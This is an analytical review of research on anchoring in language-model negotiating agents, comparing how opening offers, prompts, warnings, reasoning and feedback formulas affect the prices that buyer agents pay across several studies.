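The payment figures have other explanations besides anchoring. They are totals, so a larger order raises both the opening offer and the final payment. They also combine results from nine models and four settings for how much delay hurt each side. The average price per unit was about 45 when delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, and about 37 when it hurt the seller more. A seller that knows the buyer is in a hurry has good reason to open high and expect a high price, so the opening offer and the final price would be correlated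 because of the buyer's hurry.

Liang and Xu also calculated how fully rational negotiators, who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, would play. When such a buyer opens, it makes an offer that the seller accepts at once, so the first offer becomes the final contract and the two would correlate perfectly across these negotiations. By this standard the agents' correlation of 0.911 is, if anything, too low, so a high correlation isn't in itself a sign of bias.

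If both sides are rational and the seller opens, high-demand buyers accept immediately and low-demand buyers make a counteroffer, which the seller accepts. The first offer should therefore predict the outcome better for high-demand buyers, as it did among the agents. But the agents took about three rounds to reach a deal, compared with an average of 1.25 under rational play. The seller agents also opened with a quantity suited to an average buyer, whereas a rational seller would choose terms for one type of buyer.

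The agents also did not gain much by moving first. Buyers captured 54.1% of the gains when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did. This 1.3-percentage-point difference is smaller than the four points rational play would produce. It equals about 0.04 standard deviations, compared with the 0.42 that Petrowsky and colleagues found among people.

### Opening habits, responses and slopes

In self-play, a high correlation may come from how the model opens or how it responds. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's sellers hardly concede, the final price will stay close to the opening even against a buyer that can't be anchored. If its sellers concede easily but its buyers adjust their offers to the asking price, the final price will also stay close to the opening. A principal who wants a buying agent needs to know how the buyer responds, but a correlation from self-play combines that with the seller's behaviour.

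In Liang and Xu's games between different models, a model's share of the gains varied widely with its counterparty. As a seller, Qwen3-Max kept about 9% of the gains against itself, 21% against Gemini 3 Pro and 34% against GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro divided the gains almost equally with itself, but as a buyer it took 67% on average from the other two. Liang and Xu link this to its aggressive first offers, which claimed 82% to 92% of the gains. The advantage disappeared when it played itself because its counterparty was equally demanding. The link is plausible but not established, because Gemini 3 Pro's concessions also differed from those of its opponents.

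Even a correlation free of all these problems would not give the amount of money at stake. A buyer's principal wants to know how much more the agent pays when the seller opens 10 higher. That is the slope, and for a straight-line relationship

slope = Pearson correlation × (standard deviation of final prices / standard deviation of first offers)

How much final prices change with first offers depends on the spread of both, as well as on their correlation. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and first offers have a standard deviation of 10. If final prices have a standard deviation of 2, the slope is 0.18, so an opening 10 higher goes with a price 1.80 higher. If final prices vary as much as first offers do, the same opening goes with a price 9 higher. A Spearman correlation is even less informative about the size of the change, because it would be 1 even if each extra unit in the opening raised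 the price by only one cent.

The slope of final price on first offer also doesn't distinguish between learning, concession and bias. If a buyer always opens at 30 and the two sides then take turns moving halfway to each other's latest offer, starting with the seller, the slope on the seller's first offer is a third and the correlation is 1, even though neither learning nor bias is involved.

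## Experiments that change the anchor

Takenami and colleagues had agents negotiate over the same items with and without an instruction telling the seller to open high. This comparison comes closer than a correlation to showing what a negotiation would have produced if the seller had opened higher.

### Telling the seller to open high

They drew 161 items, each with a target price for both sides, from CraigslistBargain, a public dataset of haggling over classified ads. The agents negotiated over each item twice in each of three conditions, for a total of 322 negotiations per condition. They also had random personalities, described by adjectives such as "very timid" or "a bit nervous".

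In the baseline, neither agent's prompt mentioned anchoring. In the "seller opens high" condition, the seller's prompt explained anchoring and told the seller to make an initial offer above its target, but didn't specify how far above. In the "buyer also warned" condition, the buyer's prompt disclosed this plan and suggested three responses: keeping its own target in mind, countering with a low figure, and asking the seller to justify the price.

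Takenami and colleagues measured the damage as

susceptibility = buyer's utility in the baseline − buyer's utility when the seller opens high

on the scale where 1 is the buyer's target and 0 is its limit. The table shows the buyer's average utility when the same model played both sides. Llama 3 is a Meta model and Qwen2.5 an Alibaba one.

| Model | Baseline | Seller opens high | Buyer also warned | Susceptibility |
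|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 | 0.41 |

(GPT-4o's 0.38 comes from unrounded utilities.) For every model, all the differences between conditions were statistically significant.

These utilities can be converted into prices because the study sets the buyer's limit 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. A utility of u therefore corresponds to a price 0.7 × (1 − u) of the way. GPT-4o's buyers settled 73% of the way to the seller's target in the baseline and 99% of the way when the seller opened high. Llama 3's buyers went from 41% to 85%.

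Llama 3 was therefore the most susceptible model, but its buyers still paid less after a high opening than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's buyers lost less partly because they were already paying high prices in the baseline. A low susceptibility score doesn't make a model a good negotiator, since a buyer that always paid the seller's target price would score zero.

Results for individual items varied widely, partly because some targets were close together. For a stool with targets of $15 and $13, the implied limit is $14.40, so a one-dollar change in price changes the buyer's utility by 0.71. Personality explained almost none of the variation in susceptibility. Correlations between susceptibility and five standard personality traits, computed separately for six models, were all between −0.10 and 0.10.

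### One apartment, two negotiations

In one pair of transcripts, two copies of GPT-4o bargain over an apartment. The seller's target is 2,550 dollars and the buyer's is 1,530. These targets imply that the buyer's limit is 1,530 + 0.7 × 1,020 = 2,244 dollars.

| Offer | Baseline | Seller told to open high |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's opening | 2,550 | 2,750 |
| Buyer's first counteroffer | 1,530 | 1,530 |
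| Seller's second offer | 2,300 | 2,650 |
| Buyer's second counteroffer | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Seller's third offer, which the buyer accepts | 2,150 | 2,450 |

The baseline price gives the buyer a utility of (2,244 − 2,150) / (2,244 − 1,530) = 0.13. At 2,450, which is above a limit the buyer never saw, the utility is −0.29.

The higher opening had no visible effect on the buyer's counteroffers, which were 1,530 and then 1,900 in both negotiations. (In the high-opening version, 1,900 is the midpoint of the range the buyer proposed, 1,800 to 2,000.) But the seller made a smaller concession after the same counteroffer, lowering its price by 100 when it was instructed to open high, compared with 250 in the baseline.

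In the baseline, the seller's first concession covered 24.5% of the gap between the two sides' offers, and its next one covered 37.5%. If the other seller had opened at 2,750 and conceded at the same rates, its third offer would have been about 2,244. By this rough calculation, the higher opening accounts for about 94 dollars of the 300-dollar difference in price, and slower concessions account for the other 206.

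The buyer still accepted 2,450, which was 550 above its last offer. In the baseline, it had accepted a price only 250 above its last offer. Anchoring could explain the difference, since 2,450 looks more reasonable after an opening of 2,750. But the two deals weren't quite the same, because the seller had also said that it might include utilities or more flexible lease terms, and the buyer's prompt allowed it to pay more if there were "other perks".

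One pair of transcripts can't show how often sellers hardened in this way, and some of the difference may be chance. But it illustrates the experiment's main weakness, which is that the instruction to use anchoring "to gain an advantage in the negotiation" could change the seller's later offers as well as its opening. Susceptibility therefore measures how much a buyer loses when the seller's prompt includes that instruction. A buyer's principal has good reason to care about this loss, but it doesn't measure how strongly a number influences the buyer.

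### Satisfaction after a worse deal

After each negotiation, both agents answered 16 questions on a seven-point scale, taken from a questionnaire that psychologists had designed for people. Buyers' satisfaction barely changed when the seller opened high. GPT-4o buyers rated the outcome 5.00, compared with 4.96 in the baseline, and the process 5.42, compared with 5.30. GPT-4 buyers rated the outcome 4.33, compared with 4.37 in the baseline.

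Takenami and colleagues suggest that buyers see bargaining a seller down from a high price as a success. This may be true in general, but it doesn't fit the apartment example very well, where the seller came down by 400 dollars in the baseline and by only 300 after opening high. The buyer who paid more rated its own outcome one point lower, but rated the seller higher for listening and for considering its wishes.

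The ratings also depend on how the question is asked. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the finished dialogues and asked for new ratings, its answers hardly varied between attempts, but some averages were a full point higher than the originals. Changes of a tenth of a point between conditions therefore mean little. The large fall in utility without a matching fall in satisfaction is more informative, because it suggests that a principal can't detect a bad deal by asking the agent whether it is satisfied.

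### What the warning changed

The warning recovered about a sixth of the loss for GPT-4o, a quarter for GPT-4, 30% for Llama 3 and half for Qwen2.5. Takenami and colleagues compare this with research finding that people who know about anchoring are still affected by it.

Besides the warning about anchoring, the agents' prompt included the information that this seller's opening offer would be higher than its real target, so some of the improvement may come from knowing this about the seller. The prompt also suggested three responses, which could have helped even without the warning.

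A principal who only wants a better price can use the whole package without knowing which part works. But the warning was true in every condition where the package was tested. A buyer told that every opening price is inflated could lose deals with sellers whose first price is close to their limit.

### Whether longer reasoning protects a buyer

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they respond, so they have more opportunity to question the seller's price. Takenami and colleagues tested two of them as buyers, OpenAI's o1 and QwQ, which Alibaba developed from Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and o1 each bought from GPT-4o, while Qwen2.5 and QwQ each bought from Qwen2.5.

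| Buyer | Baseline utility | Loss when the seller opens high | Loss when also warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models less prone to anchoring. Without a warning, the results support this only for QwQ, which lost significantly less than Qwen2.5, while o1 lost about as much as GPT-4o. With a warning, both reasoning models lost significantly less than the models they were compared with, and QwQ's loss disappeared. Reasoning may have helped these buyers apply the advice in their prompts more than it helped them notice the problem on their own.

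Both reasoning models also got better deals than their non-reasoning counterparts in every condition. After a high opening, o1's average utility was −0.19 and GPT-4o's was −0.41, although the opening had lowered both by about the same amount. Takenami and colleagues also compared warned GPT-4o and o1 buyers in 50 cases where both faced the same opening, and o1 paid less in 35 of them. For the apartment, with the seller opening at 2,850, o1 paid 1,950 and GPT-4o paid 2,400. But o1 was the better bargainer in general and would probably have paid less at any opening, so this isn't evidence that the opening influenced it less.

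### Anchors in single judgments

Researchers can test anchoring without any bargaining by showing a model a number and asking for one estimate. Lou and Sun ran an early experiment of this kind on financial assessments in 2024. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tests whether longer reasoning reduces anchoring.

Kraishan gave seven models five management scenarios, each with and without an anchor. Each model answered each version ten times by choosing an option on a numbered scale. The score was the shift in the average answer towards the anchor, as a fraction of the scale's full length. It averaged 0.163, equivalent to a shift of 1.6 options on an 11-option scale. Every model moved towards the anchor, with scores from 0.11 for a reasoning version of Qwen3 to 0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning.

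Kraishan also varied the limit on reasoning length from zero to 8,192 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437 tokens at the lowest positive limit and 620 at the highest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit, and the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Qwen sometimes didn't follow it. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used, and found no reliable decline in anchoring as reasoning grew longer. The study's five scenarios are too few to rule out a small benefit, and the results can't be extended to reasoning much longer than these models produced.

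This doesn't necessarily contradict the results for QwQ. A buyer that reasons for longer may plan its concessions better or remember its target, and so pay less, even if the seller's price has the same effect on its estimate of what the item is worth. QwQ was also trained differently from Qwen2.5, so the length of its reasoning isn't the only difference between them.

Kraishan's other remedy was an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. It reduced the score in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, about 9% of the effect. The reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057), and two of the seven models did not improve.

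Other researchers are looking for the source of the effect inside the models. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Huang and colleagues that used activation patching, which copies a model's internal signals from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. They found that anchoring-related effects can appear in relatively early layers of the model. If so, the number may influence the model before it writes any reasoning, which would fit Kraishan's results. The paper itself ranks many internal components and connections by their contribution to anchoring, using an approximation of activation patching that takes less compute.

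The same paper cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that confidence matters more than accuracy. Models resisted anchors when they were confident and followed them when they were unsure, whether or not their original answers were right. For a negotiating agent, this suggests that anchoring may be strongest on unusual items with no obvious market price. Giving the agent a well-supported valuation before it sees the seller's offer might help, but an agent that is confident in a wrong valuation would resist a price it should learn from.

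### Two opening prices for the same camera

In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) introduced AgoraBench, a set of simulated markets for nine kinds of product. In its simplest market, they compared sellers who opened at $550 and $520 for a camera, and added a version in which the buyer made the first offer. The buyers were three versions of Google's Gemini, and the table shows the average prices they paid.

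| Buyer | Seller opens at 550 | Seller opens at 520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 444.6 | 432.1 | 422.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 470.2 | 455.4 | 434.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 481.4 | 476.0 | 485.6 |

All three buyers paid more when the seller opened higher. Each extra dollar in the opening offer was associated with a price increase of 42 cents for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 49 cents for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 18 cents for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Oh and colleagues attribute this to anchoring. But if the buyer's first counteroffer stays the same and the two sides then take turns moving halfway to the other's latest offer, starting with the seller, the price rises by 33 cents per extra dollar without any bias. The averages come from ten negotiations per pair of models and have no margins of error, so they don't establish that any of the three increases differs from 33 cents.

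The seller's instructions may also have differed between the two conditions. In a published AgoraBench transcript, the seller mentions a listed price of 550 in its private reasoning and decides to start there. A seller whose instructions list 550 may see accepting 450 as a bigger concession than a seller whose instructions list 520, and may bargain harder throughout.

Letting the buyer make the first offer lowered the average price for two of the models, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more than in either of the other versions of the experiment, possibly because its first offer was too generous. Oh and colleagues see a potential first-mover advantage in these results. Liang and Xu used a much larger sample and newer models, and found that buyers gained little from going first.

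The camera results had already appeared in Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025), *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*. The 2026 version adds tests of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other newer models, but it does not test them with different opening prices.

### Feedback that depends on the opening price

Oh and colleagues also tried to make buyers bargain better by putting a scoring formula, MERIT, in their prompts:

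score = 1.01 × (limit − price) / (limit − cost) + 0.88 × (opening − price) / (opening − cost) + 1.10 × match

Here "cost" is the seller's cost, which the buyer has to estimate, and "opening" is the seller's first price. "Match" is 1 if the buyer gets the product it wanted and less if it settles for a substitute. The weights come from a survey in which people chose the better of two negotiations from the buyer's point of view. The buyer was prompted to maximize the score by assuming the lowest realistic cost and pushing the price down without losing the deal.

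Buyers with this prompt paid less. Against a DeepSeek-v3.2 seller in single-product markets, GPT-5.1's average price fell from 278.6 to 270.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 295.0 to 281.5, and both still closed at least 99% of deals. Much of the gain seems to come from thinking about the seller, since a different prompt that asked the buyer to consider the seller's likely cost and flexibility, but didn't contain the formula, raised GPT-4o's score about as much.

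None of this shows whether the feedback reduces the effect of the opening price. A buyer could pay 10 less at every opening price and still pay 42 cents more for each extra dollar the seller asks. Oh and colleagues would have had to repeat the comparison of 550 and 520 with the feedback in place to see whether the gap in prices narrowed.

The formula gives some reason for doubt because it rewards the buyer for the distance between the opening and the final price. Suppose the buyer's limit is 500 and the seller's cost is 400. Buying at 450 after an opening of 520 earns the same score as buying at 454.60 after an opening of 550, or at about 467 after an opening of 700. A seller can thus raise the buyer's score for a worse deal by starting higher. At any given opening, the buyer still scores more by paying less, so the formula doesn't reward accepting a higher price. But a deal at 500, which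 gains the buyer nothing, still scores about 1.4 after an opening of 550, while a failed negotiation scores zero.

The opening price can also affect the buyer indirectly, through the buyer's estimate of the seller's cost. In one example, a buyer first assumed a cost of 300, then raised its estimate to 350 after the seller came down by 50. Learning from concessions is sensible, but a seller can exploit it by opening high and conceding slowly.

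Oh and colleagues also tested a pricing rule that ignores the seller's offers and raises the buyer's bid steadily from 50% to 100% of its budget, so the seller's opening offer can't raise the bids. Claude Sonnet 4.5, buying under this rule, closed only 67% of deals but earned an average profit of 40.6 per negotiation, compared with 19.6 under the feedback prompt. DeepSeek-v3.2 closed 12% of deals and earned 6.3, compared with 24.1 under the prompt. Resisting anchoring completely can increase profit or greatly reduce it, depending on how long the other side is willing to wait.

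### Holding everything but the number fixed

In a cleaner experiment, the researcher would write the seller's first message, change only the price in it, and measure the buyer's first counteroffer. This is much easier with language models than with people, because a model can reply many times from the same starting point without remembering its earlier replies.

The researcher could then have a seller agent take over, with the same prompt in every condition. The final prices would show the full effect of the opening, including its effect on the seller, which would see the scripted number as its own first offer. A seller may be more reluctant to drop to 2,150 if its first offer was 2,750 than if it was 2,550.

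To measure how much the instruction matters, a researcher would run all four combinations of opening (normal or high) and prompt (ordinary or anchoring). Takenami and colleagues compared only two: an ordinary prompt with whatever opening the seller chose, and an anchoring prompt with a higher one. They avoided fixed numbers because, in an earlier study, Xia and colleagues had always set the anchor at the same multiple of the target price. Letting the seller choose makes the results less dependent on one multiple, but the researcher no longer controls the number. A script with several openings would keep that control and still make the results less dependent on one multiple.

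*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence on first counteroffers from simulated markets with several buyers and sellers. The first agent to act posted an offer, and the profit it sought varied widely between runs. Agents on the same side had to improve on that offer to trade, so their prices stayed close to it. Agents on the opposite side could start anywhere, but their opening offers also clustered around a level set by the first offer. This clustering comes closer to showing an effect on the recipient than a correlation with final prices does. But the agents chose the first offers themselves, and a recipient might reasonably treat such an offer as information about the market.

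Among experiments on recent models, *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using a scripted counterparty. It tests 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A program decides the counterparty's prices, and a language model only puts those decisions into words. The program draws the opening price at random, and every tested model faces the same 1,800 negotiations, with the same hidden limits and equally harsh openings. The counterparty can't take a harder line because of a paragraph in its prompt, which removes the main problem with Takenami and colleagues' design.

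The opening still affects the counterparty's later offers, because each new offer starts from the previous one. Leaving aside random variation, the program closes a fraction of the remaining distance to its reservation price with each concession. If that fraction is 20%, raising the opening by 100 raises the offer after three concessions by about 51. An analyst would have to subtract this effect, which is possible because the program's rules are known.

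In Zhang and colleagues' main results, even the stronger models got less than they could have. When a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% of the bargaining range on average and GPT-5.5 captured 61%, while the older GPT-4o-mini captured 19%. These figures average over harsh and mild openings, so they don't show how much a harsh opening costs the agent.

In each round, the agents also reported their beliefs about the counterparty, including its reservation price. No frontier model's beliefs became more accurate over ten rounds, although each offer gave the model more evidence. An analyst could use the same reports to test whether a harsher opening makes the estimated reservation price less accurate.

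However, better beliefs might not lead to better offers. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities in each round, it closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of the best strategy they could compute. When they told it the counterparty's actual reservation price, urgency and bargaining stance, it more than closed the gap. The model could use known facts but gained almost nothing from accurate probabilities, which are usually all that a first offer can provide.

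## Turn-by-turn records and reasoning traces

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, looked for the stage of a negotiation at which knowledge about the counterparty goes unused. They recorded every offer in a set of simulated car sales and each agent's reasoning trace, the private text a model writes before it sends a message.

### Ten terms and a first price

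The agents had to agree on ten terms: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. Buyers could pay $20,000 to $45,000, and sellers could accept $25,000 to $55,000. For each trial, the software drew random weights for how much each side cared about each term. An agent's utility was the weighted sum of the terms, rescaled so that 0 was its walk-away point and 1 was its ideal contract. Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model, played both sides, and Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

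When price matters more to one side than to the other, both can gain if that side gets a better price and concedes something else in return. Suppose price has a weight of 0.10 for the buyer, whose price range is 25 thousand dollars wide, and 0.30 for the seller, whose range is 30 thousand wide. Raising the price by 5 thousand lowers the buyer's utility by 0.10 × 5/25 = 0.02 and raises the seller's by 0.30 × 5/30 = 0.05. If the seller adds a warranty that raises the buyer's utility by 0.03 and lowers the seller's by 0.02, both are better off. If agents bargained this way, the final price would be high when the seller cared more about price and low when the buyer did.

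In 123 sedan deals, the final price was only weakly related to either side's price weight but strongly related to the first price either side proposed. Cosentino and colleagues show this in scatter plots without correlation coefficients, so the strength of the relationship is hard to compare with the correlations in other studies.

The result does make learning a less likely explanation. If the other side were learning from the first price how much the opener cares about price, the opener's price weight would predict the first price and, through it, the final price, but it barely did. The other side couldn't have learned anything about the opener's limits from the first price either, because limits were the same in every trial, although the agents had no way of knowing that.

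Bias and mechanical concession remain possible explanations, and the software made mechanical concession more likely. When an agent's offer left out a term, the program filled it in from the other side's previous offer. A first price could therefore stay in place simply because neither agent mentioned it again while they discussed the nine other terms, such as the warranty.

The prompts also include two examples of how to word an offer that mention a truck at around $35,000, halfway between the seller's minimum of $25,000 and the buyer's maximum of $45,000. Some agents may have taken their opening price from these examples, in which case the prompt was the source of the anchor. The printed prompts also describe each preference only as critical, important or flexible, which alone would weaken the relationship between exact weights and prices.

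### What the agents knew and what they conceded

Cosentino and colleagues ran 100 trials in each of four conditions, in which a ranked summary of the other side's preferences went to neither agent, only the buyer, only the seller, or both.

A language model read each agent's traces and extracted claims such as "the seller wants a higher price" to measure how accurate the agent's beliefs were. A claim counted as correct if it named one of the five things that mattered most to the other side and got the direction right. Informed agents' accuracy passed about 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, though sellers were slower than buyers. But their prompts repeated the summary at every turn, so a high score shows mainly that the agents mentioned the summary in their reasoning. Uninformed agents also did better than chance, which is stronger evidence that the model can infer preferences from a conversation.

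Two further measures compare those beliefs with the agent's next offer. Concession towards the counterparty adds up every change in the direction that the agent thinks the other side wants:

concession = sum, over the terms mentioned, of max(0, believed direction × change)

The believed direction is +1 if the agent thinks the other side wants more of something and −1 if it thinks the other side wants less. Changes are fractions of the term's range. Own gain covers the agent's own top priorities:

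own gain = average, over those priorities, of (preferred direction × change)

For example, suppose a seller wants a high price, late delivery and a low trade-in value, and believes that the buyer wants a lower price and faster delivery. In one offer, it lowers the price by 0.10, the delivery time by 0.05 and the trade-in value by 0.06. The first two changes are a concession of 0.15. The seller's own gain is (−0.10 − 0.05 + 0.06) / 3 = −0.03, so it has given up more on its priorities than it asked for in return.

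On turns when agents made this kind of concession, their own gain was typically near zero or negative. When only one side was informed, it tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Qwen3 sellers generally made offers that favoured what they thought the buyer wanted, while Qwen3 buyers did the opposite. DeepSeek-R1 buyers and sellers accommodated each other.

Own gain compares an agent's offer only with its own previous offer, so it gives no credit to a seller who lowers the price and gets a better trade-in value in the buyer's next offer. The final contracts are better evidence of whether concessions pay off. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior sold for about the same price as those who got their choice, with an average difference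 of less than $1,000.

The table shows how the information changed the results.

| Who was informed | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing only the seller raised the buyer's utility by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss is less than twice its standard error. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost only 0.016. So the evidence that the information didn't help sellers is stronger than the evidence that it hurt them.

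In a second experiment, Cosentino and colleagues averaged utility over only the completed deals. If they did the same here, the buyer's gain disappears when each failed negotiation is counted as zero. Its average then goes from 0.57 to 0.56 between conditions, while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. DeepSeek-R1's buyers still gain on this measure, from 0.57 to 0.64, because about a tenth of negotiations failed in each condition.

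Sellers in these games accommodated buyers without getting anything in return, so their errors favoured the buyer. This differs from anchoring on a number, since a seller can concede the interior before anyone has named a price. Sycophancy is one possible explanation. The prompts also told agents that making a deal was important and that they should seriously consider any offer that seemed reasonable, but buyers received the same advice. Part of the pattern may be specific to Qwen3-Max, which was also a weak seller in Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations.

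### Requiring something in return

The prompts already told informed agents never to concede anything the other side valued without getting something in return. In the second experiment, Cosentino and colleagues enforced this with a template. Before every offer, each agent had to name a concession and a demand, then combine them in the form "I'll give them this if they give me that". The table shows how far the final deals were from the nearest efficient deal, where neither side can do better without making the other worse off.

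| Condition | Distance from an efficient deal | No deal |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed, no plan | 0.084 | 5% |
| Uninformed, with plan | 0.095 | 5% |
| Informed, no plan | 0.053 | 13% |
| Informed, with plan | 0.058 | 20% |

The plan did not make deals more efficient, whether or not the agents were informed. DeepSeek-R1 showed no clear improvement either. Among informed Qwen3 agents, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%, but with 100 trials per condition that difference could easily be chance. Negotiations without information or a plan failed in 13% of trials in the first experiment and 5% in the second.

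In one pair of traces, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a trade-in allowance of 7,000 dollars. The seller then planned to include accessories and demand that the trade-in go back to 5,000. Each offer was a reasonable exchange, but the seller's undid the buyer's. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that agents can state a trade but can't coordinate trades over several turns.

Because both agents had to write plans, the experiment doesn't show whether a principal would benefit from giving the template to its own agent alone. It also doesn't show whether a plan weakens the relationship between the first price and the final one. An agent could demand something in return for every concession and still make all its offers close to the seller's opening price.

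### Concession curves in a house sale

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, described the whole sequence of offers with a curve. Their buyer would pay up to 235,000 dollars for a house, and their seller would accept no less than 225,000. Each of four small OpenAI models played both sides in 100 negotiations, and the researchers compared them with people who had bargained over the same house in an earlier study. They fitted a separate curve to each side's offers:

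offer at turn x = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, so offers stay between d − b and d + b. The parameter a sets how abruptly they change, and c helps set when. Unlike the usual one-parameter curves, this one can describe an agent that holds firm, concedes quickly and then holds firm again. Shah and colleagues call d the "anchor", but it is the centre of the agent's own offers and doesn't measure any pull from the counterparty.

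They also calculated a rigidity index:

rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × number of turns)

The term 1.32/|a| is the number of turns between the curve's two sharpest bends, the period when offers change fastest. In a five-turn negotiation, a = 1 gives a rigidity of 0.74, which means concessions come in a short burst, while a = 0.3 gives 0.12, which means offers move steadily throughout. Human buyers had a typical rigidity of 0.64, and buyers played by the four models ranged from 0.008 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.39 for GPT-4.1-nano. Model sellers were much closer to human sellers.

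These figures should be read with caution because the negotiations averaged only five or six turns. A curve with four adjustable parameters will fit almost any short run of offers that moves in one direction. It can't describe offers that reverse an earlier concession, which Oh and colleagues observed, especially in smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini.

Shah and colleagues tested the effect of dialogue by having the agents exchange either free text or only numbers. The median price among people was $230,000 in both formats. The models' medians ranged from $225,000 to $228,500 with dialogue, and removing it changed none of them by more than $500, so dialogue seems to have had little effect on price. But the buyer prompts printed in the paper set a target of $225,000, the same as the seller's minimum. If all buyers had that target, it could explain both the low prices and the small effect of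 dialogue.

Market information mattered more. The researchers varied each side's urgency and alternatives across six more scenarios, and ran each with and without a description of the house and three recent sales nearby. GPT-4.1-mini's median price was 225,000 in all six scenarios without this context and between 230,000 and 233,800 with it. GPT-4o-mini's was 225,000 in every scenario with context. GPT-4.1-nano settled at 231,000 or more without context, and reached the buyer's limit of 235,000 in five of the six scenarios with it.

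The three nearby houses had sold for 124 to 125 dollars per square foot. At that rate, this 1,846-square-foot house is worth about 230,000 dollars, the price that people reached. Recent sales are good evidence of value, so GPT-4.1-mini was right to raise its price in response to them, although it usually raised it somewhat too much. GPT-4o-mini's prices show no sign of being influenced by them. The models also responded erratically to the strength of each side's position. With context, o4-mini's buyers paid a median of 235,000 dollars to a seller who urgently needed to sell, but only 226,300 to one who could wait.

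### Whether the pull lasts

No negotiation study of language-model agents appears to have measured how strongly the counterparty's first number affects offers in each round. None seems to have withdrawn the number or proved it wrong partway through, then checked whether its effect on later offers faded. In an experiment on people by Petrowsky and colleagues, the opening offer explained more of the variation in the last counteroffer than in the first. But this increase may reflect buyers learning how tough the seller was, since sellers who opened higher were also tougher.

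The pull could last longer in an agent, because the opening stays in the text that the model receives. If a seller opens at 550 and later says this was a typing error, both the number and the correction are still in the text when the model writes its tenth reply. Midpoint concessions would also carry the opening into later offers, even if the model had no bias. The negotiation's rules can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues' TERMS-Bench allows offers to move only towards the counterparty, so a buyer whose first counteroffer is too high can't lower it after learning more.

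The closest evidence on persistence comes from a resource-sharing game in Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*. Two agents bought materials from a common pool for their private projects. They sent up to five messages each and then chose their purchases separately. If they asked for more in total than the pool held, neither earned anything. Each game had four rounds, and in some games the software erased one agent's memory of the earlier rounds.

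Pairs of Qwen 3.5 Flash agents often got stuck on an early plan. Yao and colleagues looked at rounds in which the agents' goals were fully compatible but they did not make the best available purchases. Pairs that remembered earlier rounds repeated their previous purchases in 31 of 51 of these rounds, compared with 5 of 24 when one agent's memory had been erased. Across all models, agents earned something in 83.3% of the rounds that followed an overdrawn pool, so a visible failure usually led to a better plan.

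This suggests that an early number can persist because it stays in the conversation, and that obvious evidence against it can weaken its influence. But the number was the pair's own plan, which had already earned them something, rather than an opponent's asking price. A seller's inflated opening price also rarely produces a visible failure, since the buyer gets the item and never learns it could have paid less.

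In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of persistence in 1,049 games where one agent asked another for money. The agent being asked held $100 and was instructed to keep as much as possible. It went on to give everything away in 4% of games when its first gift was $5 or less, compared with 80% when its first gift was between $25 and $50. A first concession may make later ones easier, but the same pattern would appear if some models were more generous throughout, which is plausible because models differed widely in how much they gave away.

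A researcher could test whether an anchor persists by editing the conversation halfway through a negotiation. One group of buyers would continue with the seller's opening offer still in the text, another with it deleted, and a third with it kept but a credible correction added. If only deletion changed the later offers, the opening offer would still be influencing buyers who had reason to disregard it.

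### What a reasoning trace can show

A trace can show what an agent noticed. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025) includes the private reasoning from a game in which the seller's cost was 40 and the buyer's limit was 60. The seller, instructed to beg and plead, opened at 80 and wrote that this would leave room to come down. In its trace, the buyer called the emotional appeal a negotiation tactic, noted that 80 was far above its limit, and decided to counter at 40.

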